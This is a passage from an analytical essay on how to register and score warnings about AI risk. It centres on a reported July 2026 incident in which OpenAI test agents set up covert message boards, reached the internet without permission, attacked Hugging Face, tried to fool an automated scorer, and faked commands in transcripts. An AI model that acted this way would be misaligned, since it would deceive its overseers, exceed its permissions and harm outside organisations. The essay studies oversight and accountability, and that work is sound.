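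The defenders seem to be right that few predictions have failed, but this is partly because few were made. If the statements of 2023 were too vague to count as false alarms, they can't be counted as hits after the Hugging Face hack either. The critics also need a list of warnings and deadlines to show a high rate of false alarms.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy so far on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Someone who is excellent at predicting AI test scores may therefore be no better than anyone else at judging the chance of a catastrophe. But the comparison used only 38 short-term questions, and few of them were about AI. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

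## Was the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion foreseen?

METR foresaw part of the intrusion. On 19 May 2026, 53 days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR warned that AI agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start running without permission. Unlike most claims to have foreseen the intrusion, this was a dated statement from an identifiable body. But METR gave no probability or deadline, and the July events only partly resemble what it described.

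### Events and decisions

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026 traces the trouble to that spring. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal software server asking other agents for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, although OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, as well as some of the unauthorized internet access.

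On 27 June OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the message board and to a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the server to fail. Staff who investigated the next day found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had a new board and internet access again.

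The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff began stopping the test only after another alert on 19 July, and connected the test with the intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

### METR's warning

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at the time "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust, meaning hard for a company to find and shut down. METR expected the plausible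 robustness of such deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months".

The report's lead time depends on which event made the problem evident.

| Event | Date | Lead time of METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents | 12 May | −7 days |
| Internal team's observation | about 26 May | about 7 days |
| Monitoring alert | 27 June | 39 days |
| Start of the intrusion | 11 July | 53 days |
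| Hugging Face's disclosure | 16 July | 58 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure | 21 July | 63 days |

A register that used public disclosure by default would show a lead of 63 days. The 7-day lead over the internal observation is a better test of independent foresight. METR wasn't repeating OpenAI's suspicions about the message board, unless someone at OpenAI noticed it earlier than the company has said. But METR did know of milder misbehaviour that companies had reported to it privately.

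The first note came on 12 May, a week before METR's report. But METR had sent the companies a draft one week before its planned publication date, so it had probably written the warning by about the same day as the note. A timestamp on the draft would have let METR prove this. The date of the first note is open to argument, because OpenAI's list of key events begins on 20 April, when agents first wrote an arbitrary file to the server.

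It is harder to say whether the warning came true. OpenAI's staff had launched the July agents themselves and given each one a task and a limited budget. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the incident, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that the agents lacked the permissions to launch more agents in the period she studied, though they would probably have started a rogue deployment if they had found an easy way. On a strict reading of METR's definition, then, the investigators didn't find a rogue deployment. But hundreds of agents did spend days doing things that nobody had permitted or knew about, which is close to what METR feared.

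Journalists also called the July agents "rogue", which encourages the looser reading. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The word also makes warnings harder to score, because it covers both agents that run without permission and agents that have permission to run but misbehave.

The claim about means, motive and opportunity was about the models of February and March. The main model behind the intrusion came from training runs that OpenAI began in May and June, so its behaviour can't be used to test that claim. Only METR's expectation about "the coming months" applies to July. It was about how robust rogue deployments could become, but METR's summary gives no measure of robustness that an adjudicator could apply.

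METR came closest to identifying why agents misbehave and what they do badly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which restates the May findings, describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when tasks were hard and were weaker at stealth than at engineering. Both descriptions fit the July intrusion. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also made little effort to hide from people.

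In May METR "expected" robustness to increase, but the progress report restates this flatly, saying more robust deployments "will become substantially more plausible". Anyone scoring METR should use the May text.

### What "plausibly" was worth

Sherman Kent's scale of estimative phrases gave no number for "plausibly". One reader might take it to mean 20% and another 70%. If a scorer treats the word as the probability of an event like the July intrusion, the Brier score depends on which number is used and on whether the adjudicator counts the intrusion as such an event.

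| | July counts as a match | July doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| "Plausibly" means 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| "Plausibly" means 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The same sentence, scored against the same events, can get anything from an excellent score to one much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Even treating the sentence as a forecast is generous, because METR used the word to describe what agents could do, and agents that can start a rogue deployment may never do it. A register should mark the warning "unresolved" and describe the partial match in words.

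### What surprised an investigator

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. Cotra then wrote a post about what she had initially got wrong. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* recounts five ways the findings changed Cotra's understanding. The figures below come mostly from a summary by her co-author Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

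| | What Cotra had assumed | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents had broken out separately | About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack |
| Communication | Agents occasionally saw each other's files | Agents sent about 70,000 messages on one board and used several others |
| Goal | Agents wanted the answers to the test | Most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
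| Cooperation | Not stated | Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest |
| Concealment | Agents hadn't made sophisticated attempts before | More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contained faked commands |

These surprises suggest that METR had not foreseen agents from separate tests organising themselves on this scale, since one of its own researchers first assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. The evidence is indirect, though, because the list records what one person believed in late July rather than what METR predicted in May. Some of her assumptions came from OpenAI's first announcement, which also described the agents as seeking test solutions.

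Cotra wrote the list after learning the truth, so she may misremember her assumptions. But hindsight usually makes people forget their surprises, as it did Fischhoff and Beyth's students, so an admission of surprise is more believable than a claim to have expected everything. Her list shows which parts of the incident she had not expected, although Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested in the interview that people in her community had stayed calm because it was "somewhat priced into your world model".

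Partial foresight like this is easiest to score if the warning was issued in separate parts. For example, METR could have registered four entries in May.

1. Agents will break the rules of their test environment to finish hard tasks.
2. Agents will attack an outside organisation.
3. Agents in separate tests will organise themselves into a group.
4. Agents will start other agents without permission.

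By the end of August, the first three entries would have been hits and the fourth would still have been open. METR's actual findings support giving it credit for something like the first, which was also the easiest because METR had already seen agents cheat and overreach. Giving it credit for the second would be generous, since its summary of the May report concentrates on deployments inside AI companies. What surprised Cotra counts against giving it credit for the third.

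The second entry also looks less remarkable given later disclosures. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. By 9 September, Techdirt had counted three major incidents of agents escaping their test environments. Anyone who warns of an escape now should get much less credit than someone who did so in 2025.

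The corrected account of the agents' goal shows why adjudicators shouldn't hurry. A warning that agents would hack a company to steal test answers would have looked exactly right on 21 July but mostly wrong by 26 August. By then, investigators had found that the agents could already produce an answer to any ExploitGym task within hours of setting up the July board.

### Did OpenAI miss its own warnings?

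OpenAI gave two slightly different answers on the same day. According to its technical report, "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses almost the same sentence, but with "should" instead of "could". "Should" is a much larger admission, because it means that the staff had good enough reason to react at the time, not only that someone might have reacted. Sabin took the harsher view, writing that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

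There is a good case for that view, because the early signs were specific and closely resembled what came later. In May the internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, and in July agents did both again on the way to Hugging Face. The alert of 27 June led responders to the same message board and to ExploitGym, the test that agents were taking when they attacked. By 5 July the staff had confirmed that the server was compromised, and two days later they restarted hacking tests. METR's public warning was also available to them throughout.

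In the staff's defence, each sign looked more ordinary at the time. Agents taking a hacking test will probe a network, so responders may learn little from an alert about probing. OpenAI says cheating on tests is common in all leading models. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly flat while serious cases increased sharply, so someone counting all cases in June might have seen no trend.

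Knowledge of the signs was also scattered across OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered, although another team had seen some of it in May. The August report puts all the signs on a few pages, but there may have been no one at OpenAI who could see them together in June. The staff responded to the outage by fixing the flaws they had found and reporting one to the software's maker on 6 July.

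The missing evidence is mostly about alerts that were not followed by an intrusion. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its software raised in the first half of 2026, or how often staff let a test continue and no harm followed. Suppose pausing a test costs $100,000 and would prevent an intrusion costing $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than one such alert in 200 comes before an intrusion. Staff should have paused every time if one in ten similar alerts preceded an intrusion, but they would have been right to let the tests run if it was one in a thousand. The count should separate routine alerts about network probing from alerts that responders traced to a message board, since the latter were probably much rarer.

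A fair review would also need records written at the time. The internal team's notes from late May would show whether its members thought their discovery was dangerous or just curious, and whom they told. Any reasons the on-call staff recorded on 27 June would show whether they weighed the risk of continuing or assumed that a hacking test was behaving normally. METR and Redwood Research can't provide this evidence, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and response, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July.

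The published evidence supports the harsher view most strongly for early July and least for late May. An administrator-level takeover is hard to dismiss as noise, and delaying the tests until someone understood it would probably have been a minor setback compared with what followed. The May observation is impossible to judge without knowing what the team saw and how often it saw such things.

OpenAI says its current monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company wasn't running this kind of monitoring on the tests involved. It validated the software retrospectively on one case, and for its investigation it had tuned its monitoring to recognise this kind of behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the software would have raised in the same week. Under its new rules, responders to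 the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the company keeps count of those alerts, a future review could include false-alarm figures.

Another early sign came to light after the August reports. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) describes OpenAI's admission on 5 September that its agents had also used wiki sites as message boards. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting on a dormant German wiki on 24 May, made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. He presumed that OpenAI had shut them down in June. If so, people at the company had dealt with another unauthorised board five days before the on-call staff let the test run. But Willison was guessing,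 and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki activity.

### A forecast for early 2027

In her late August post, Cotra also wrote, in a forecast Platformer quotes, that leading AI agents "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", meaning a covert and persistent one inside an AI company. Some readers thought she was predicting an AI takeover within six months, and she added an explanation on 30 August. She thought a takeover might follow from such a deployment but did not say when.

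This warning is better than most because it has an author, a date and an approximate deadline of the end of February 2027. But it can be scored only if its remaining details are settled before then.

Scoring Cotra's "likely" requires a numerical probability. The 2015 directive to American intelligence agencies defines the word as 55% to 80%, but Cotra isn't bound by that scale, and only she can say what she meant. In the interview she said "quite likely", which may or may not mean a higher probability.

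Cotra also said in the interview that her forecast held unless there was "a dramatic improvement in the security posture". AI companies have been trying to make such improvements since July. If agents fail in February, her supporters could say that security had improved, and her critics could say that she was wrong. Separate probabilities for security at the end of August and security in February would prevent this argument. Companies would have to keep a copy of their August setup so that testers could try both.

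The forecast is about an ability, so the absence of a rogue deployment wouldn't disprove it. A covert deployment could also go unreported because nobody had noticed it. Patel has pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out a persistent deployment at OpenAI after 12 July, though he doubted that there was one. Cotra warned that even a much more damaging case might never become public. Scorers who rely on news reports may therefore be able to confirm the forecast, but they will never have grounds to mark it wrong.

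Outsiders could solve most of this problem by giving agents a sealed replica of a company's systems, with the usual monitoring, and testing whether the agents can set up a deployment that lasts. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026, which could provide some of the evidence, but Cotra works there, so someone else should judge her forecast. The testers should also include models from August, because Cotra said that such a deployment might already be possible. If those models succeed, her forecast was already true when she made it and shows little foresight about the next six months.

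Finally, "covert" and "persistent" need thresholds. In the interview Cotra imagined 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 rogue agents, so 100 is a reasonable minimum. An entry, with an invented probability, might read: "There is a 70% chance that by 28 February 2027, in a replica of one of four named developers' systems as they stood on 31 August 2026, agents will start at least 100 other agents and keep them running for seven days, unnoticed by staff who don't know about the test."

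A separate entry could cover real deployments and earn credit only if a developer or an outside investigator confirms that one existed by the end of February. The entry would have to stay open long after February, because OpenAI acknowledged the activity on the German wiki more than three months after it began.

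## Who should keep the register and judge the outcomes?

An evaluation body shouldn't keep the only copy of its warnings or decide which of them came true. Governments and companies have set up several formal channels for raising concerns about AI, but they designed these channels to help regulators act and gave little thought to checking later who had been right.

### Alerts and incident reports

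The EU's "qualified alert" is the closest thing to an official warning about an AI model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send one to the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission appointed the 60-member panel on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of the members to approve an alert, which must give reasons and be submitted through a secure interface.

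Such an alert should have a reliable date because the AI Office receives it. But it doesn't have to include a probability, a deadline or a resolution rule, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish it. The alerts also won't be a complete record of the panel's concerns, because a proposal backed by 30 of the 60 members fails by one vote. An auditor would also need to see the failed proposals.

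Incident reports could show which warnings came true, although they come too late to count as warnings themselves. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours. These deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of the incident, so the reports could also establish the date the developer first observed the problem, which outsiders otherwise struggle to find out.

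But the reports are mostly confidential, and the legal thresholds exclude many incidents. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate clause covers some cases of deception by a model. The state plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, which may be too general to match with particular warnings. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These could provide a useful series of dated warnings if an auditor were allowed to read them.

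The EU has stronger powers but few people to use them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office was investigating the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, but lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the Act doesn't cover models still in testing, its reporting duty could miss incidents like the one in July.

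### Developers' own risk reports

Some developers publish regular assessments of the risks from their models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second assessment, says that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after discovering an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic was right to correct that rating, but a register should score the original.

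The public version of a risk report can also differ from the private one. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. If the true figure turns out to be 2.2, the public statement was wrong and the private one was reasonable, so a scorer has to know which version counts.

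Many of these reports compare models with thresholds the company set itself. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if crossing the threshold seems harmless, any leading developer in this position will change it or find a way to ignore it. Such a change may be sensible, but a threshold the developer can change afterwards is no use as a resolution rule.

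METR handled changing versions well in its review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic planned to revise that report in response to criticism, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the original text and one of the expected revision, and told readers to rely on the first. METR also judged the report's conclusion separately from its evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of what had emerged since the model's release, but found that the original report hadn't shown this. Without that distinction, a company could get credit for forecasting well when it had only been lucky.

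| Channel | Reliable date? | Complete? | Can outsiders audit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Yes | Only concerns with majority support | Only if the Commission publishes it |
| Incident report | Yes | Only incidents above a legal threshold | Rarely |
| Developer's risk report | Yes, once published | The company chooses what to make public | In part |

### What evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators often learn of a danger only because a developer gives them access, and the developer's terms affect what they can say about it. These terms vary widely, even for the same evaluator in the same year.

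The four companies in METR's May 2026 assessment had no right to approve the report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without any announcement, as long as it had not yet approved the release of any of its non-public information. METR admitted that it had dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such choices. The terms were stricter a month later, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

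In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that in the first assessment Anthropic used this power to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that these depended on redacted evidence. That is much better for a register than silence, because scorers can check a conclusion against events without seeing the evidence behind it.

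OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can request redactions and delays to publication, but it can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, according to Apollo's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

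The most troublesome restriction for a register is that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings. An unreleased model took part in the July intrusion. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could warn the committee but not the public, and after an incident the public wouldn't know that Transluce had been right.

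Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said by early December that OpenAI had narrowed its access, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models could act against users. A register should record such cases as "unable to assess", because readers may otherwise take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

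### When a company leaves quietly

When companies withdraw silently, an evaluator can look better or worse than it is. Suppose an evaluator writes 40 private warnings about several companies, and 24 of them (60%) later come true. If some companies leave before publication and their warnings are never published, the share of published warnings that came true could be higher or lower than 60%.

| Warnings that disappear | Published | Came true | Share |
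|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 12 that would have come true | 28 | 12 | 43% |
| 8 that would have proved wrong | 32 | 24 | 75% |

Both kinds of loss are plausible. A company might want a warning removed because it knows the warning is right and wants to hide the problem, or because it thinks the warning is unfair and is angry about it. Outsiders can't correct for the loss because they can't see how many warnings disappeared or which kind they were. In the second row, they would also count the 12 incidents as misses, although the body had warned of all of them.

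Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial. They usually count each patient in the group the patient was first assigned to, because patients who leave tend to differ from those who stay. The register's keeper could do the same by publishing the list of participating companies at the start and sealing each warning before the company sees a draft. A company could still leave, but its name would stay on the list and its sealed warnings would still count.

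The drawback is that fewer companies may take part. METR let companies leave without disclosure because it needed their cooperation, and four of the largest developers joined. A stricter process that attracted only two of them might produce a cleaner record, but of less important warnings. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies leave without giving a reason but disclose that they left.

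### What warners stand to gain

An evaluation body has reasons of its own to warn too often or too seldom. If it stays silent and a disaster follows, it gets blamed. If it warns and nothing happens, it may look foolish or annoy the developer that gives it access. The harm to its interests is B in the first case and F in the second. A body that thinks the danger has probability p and cares only about its own interests will warn if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, if p exceeds F / (F + B).

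A government institute that fears a scandal might treat a miss as 19 times worse than a false alarm, so it will warn of any incident it thinks is more than 5% likely. A small contractor that fears losing its only client might treat a false alarm as three times worse than a miss, so it will warn only if it thinks an incident is more than 75% likely. If both think an incident has a 30% chance, the institute will warn and the contractor won't. Either could also avoid both misses and false alarms by issuing a warning too vague to be wrong.

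Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies make the second problem worse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for how evaluators should report their findings. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and office space from OpenAI, but no other payment.

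Scoring would give both bodies a reason to state honest probabilities, such as 30%, because these earn the best expected Brier score. It would also discourage vagueness if vague warnings earned no credit. This will change little unless funders and officials look at the scores.

Scoring could give forecasting bodies bad incentives. A body with 20 difficult forecasts and an average Brier score of 0.20 could improve its average to 0.048 by adding 80 near-certain forecasts that score 0.01 each. It might also avoid forecasting rare catastrophes, because those forecasts can damage its record but rarely improve it. Bodies that see each other's probabilities may copy them, because nobody gets singled out for a mistake everyone made. Giving several bodies the same questions, and sealing their answers until all have replied, would reduce the padding and the copying. Neither remedy does much about the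 avoidance of rare catastrophes, so those forecasts need a separate list that doesn't affect the main score.

Developers would also gain power over an evaluator's reputation, because they often hold the only evidence that a warning came true. A company could damage an evaluator's record by refusing to confirm incidents, so the register should mark the affected warnings "unresolved" and publish how often each company refused.

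### Who should judge

METR both warned of rogue deployments and helped investigate the July intrusion, which is understandable because few organisations have the skills. But an investigator decides which transcripts to read and what to call the behaviour it finds. Even if everyone is honest, those choices could cause the investigator's own warning to be scored as a hit instead of a false alarm.

An **independent panel** is one alternative. The EU's scientific panel already has the experts and the legal standing, but it also issues alerts, so it would be judging its own. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and he has also spoken publicly about AI risks. A separate panel that never issued alerts would be more suitable, but it would depend on developers for evidence unless a law let it demand records.

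A **separate accident investigator** would have that power. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, and litigants can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which may make witnesses more candid. An AI version could establish what happened far more reliably than a panel reading company statements. But accident investigators look into accidents that have already happened, so they would see hits and misses but hardly ever false alarms, and couldn't score a whole register. They also make safety recommendations, and if an accident follows one that nobody adopted, they have an interest in saying the recommendation would have helped.

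In a **mixed panel**, the body and the developer each choose one judge, and those two choose a third. If each judge is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. The improvement will be smaller in practice because all three read the same documents, and a gap in those documents will often mislead all of them. A mixed panel is inexpensive and hard for either side to call biased, so it is a good choice for routine warnings.

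METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of agent misbehaviour, and that independent researchers lead or review in-depth investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would first establish what the agents did, under which safeguards, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the causes in training. To do this, they would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

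METR thinks that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could publish the basic facts sooner. A register's judges could issue a provisional verdict on what happened once those facts are published, then wait for the full investigation before ruling on any warning that named a cause.

It is probably best for one body to find the facts and another to score the warnings. METR or a similar body could investigate, since it has the expertise, and a mixed panel would apply the resolution rule. Another evaluator should recheck a random sample of the transcripts, so that the panel doesn't depend on one organisation's reading of them. For disasters that kill people, a public investigator with legal powers should establish the facts.

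### A model register

The register should be held by an archive or university library that doesn't evaluate models or take money from their developers. A group of governments or foundations could fund it jointly. Evaluators shouldn't hold the register, but they can agree on its format, as they have begun to do with AEF-1, a standard for reporting the conditions under which they work.

An entry might look like this invented example.

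| Field | Content | Public from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 14 of 2027 | Yes |
| Author | An evaluation body under contract to the developer | Yes |
| Received | 3 February 2027, 14:20 UTC | Yes |
| Hash | 64 characters | Yes |
| Access terms | Developer may redact; no publication about internal models | Yes |
| Warning | 30% chance that the developer's agents will reach the internet without permission by 3 August, with a resolution rule | No |
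| Prior knowledge | An engineer mentioned two similar cases in January | No |
| Recipients | The developer's head of security and a government institute, with receipts | No |
| Opening date | 3 August 2027 | Yes |
| Judges | Three names, with any ties to either side | Yes |

**Filing.** The body sends the hash to the keeper before showing the developer a draft. It sends the full text to the developer the same day, and to a government institute if the harm could spread beyond the company. A second institution holds an encrypted copy so that the body can't hide a warning that turned out badly.

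The keeper publishes the text on the opening date, or earlier if the event happens and publication is safe. A developer can ask for a delay of up to 90 days, but the judges decide whether to grant it. If part of the text has to stay secret, the judges still publish the verdict on time. A company that leaves the programme can't remove entries already filed.

The judges issue a draft verdict within 30 days. The body and the developer can each submit one written objection, and a second panel of three then decides within 60 days. Its decision is final unless new evidence emerges, in which case both verdicts stay in the register. Judges can't have worked for either side in the previous two years. OpenAI's rules for its outside assessors already include cooling-off periods.

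**The yearly table.** On the same day each year, the keeper publishes one table for each body. This one is invented too.

| 2027 | |
|---|---|
| Companies enrolled / withdrew | 6 / 1 |
| Warnings open on 1 January | 22 |
| New warnings | 40 |
| Came true | 9 |
| Did not come true, including 1 not opened on time | 15 |
| Unresolved because the developer acted | 4 |
| Unresolved because the developer withheld evidence | 2 |
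| Warnings open on 31 December | 32 |
| Listed incidents without a warning | 7 |
| Median lead time before public disclosure | 74 days |
| Brier score / score of the base rate fixed in advance | 0.17 / 0.24 |
| Unscored hunches | 11 |

In this example, 9 of the 24 scored warnings (38%) came true. Including the six unresolved warnings would put the share between 30% and 50%, depending on how they turn out. The body had warned of 9 of the 16 listed incidents, and its probabilities were noticeably more accurate than the base rate. The keeper should compile the list of incidents from regulators' reports and news coverage, because a body compiling its own list would tend to leave out the incidents it missed.

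A body can start such a register without permission if it uses only public information. For warnings based on inside access, it needs one extra clause in its contract with the developer, giving it the right to file a hash of the draft before the developer sees the draft. The hash reveals nothing about the developer's models, so the developer will find it hard to justify refusing the clause on trade-secret grounds.
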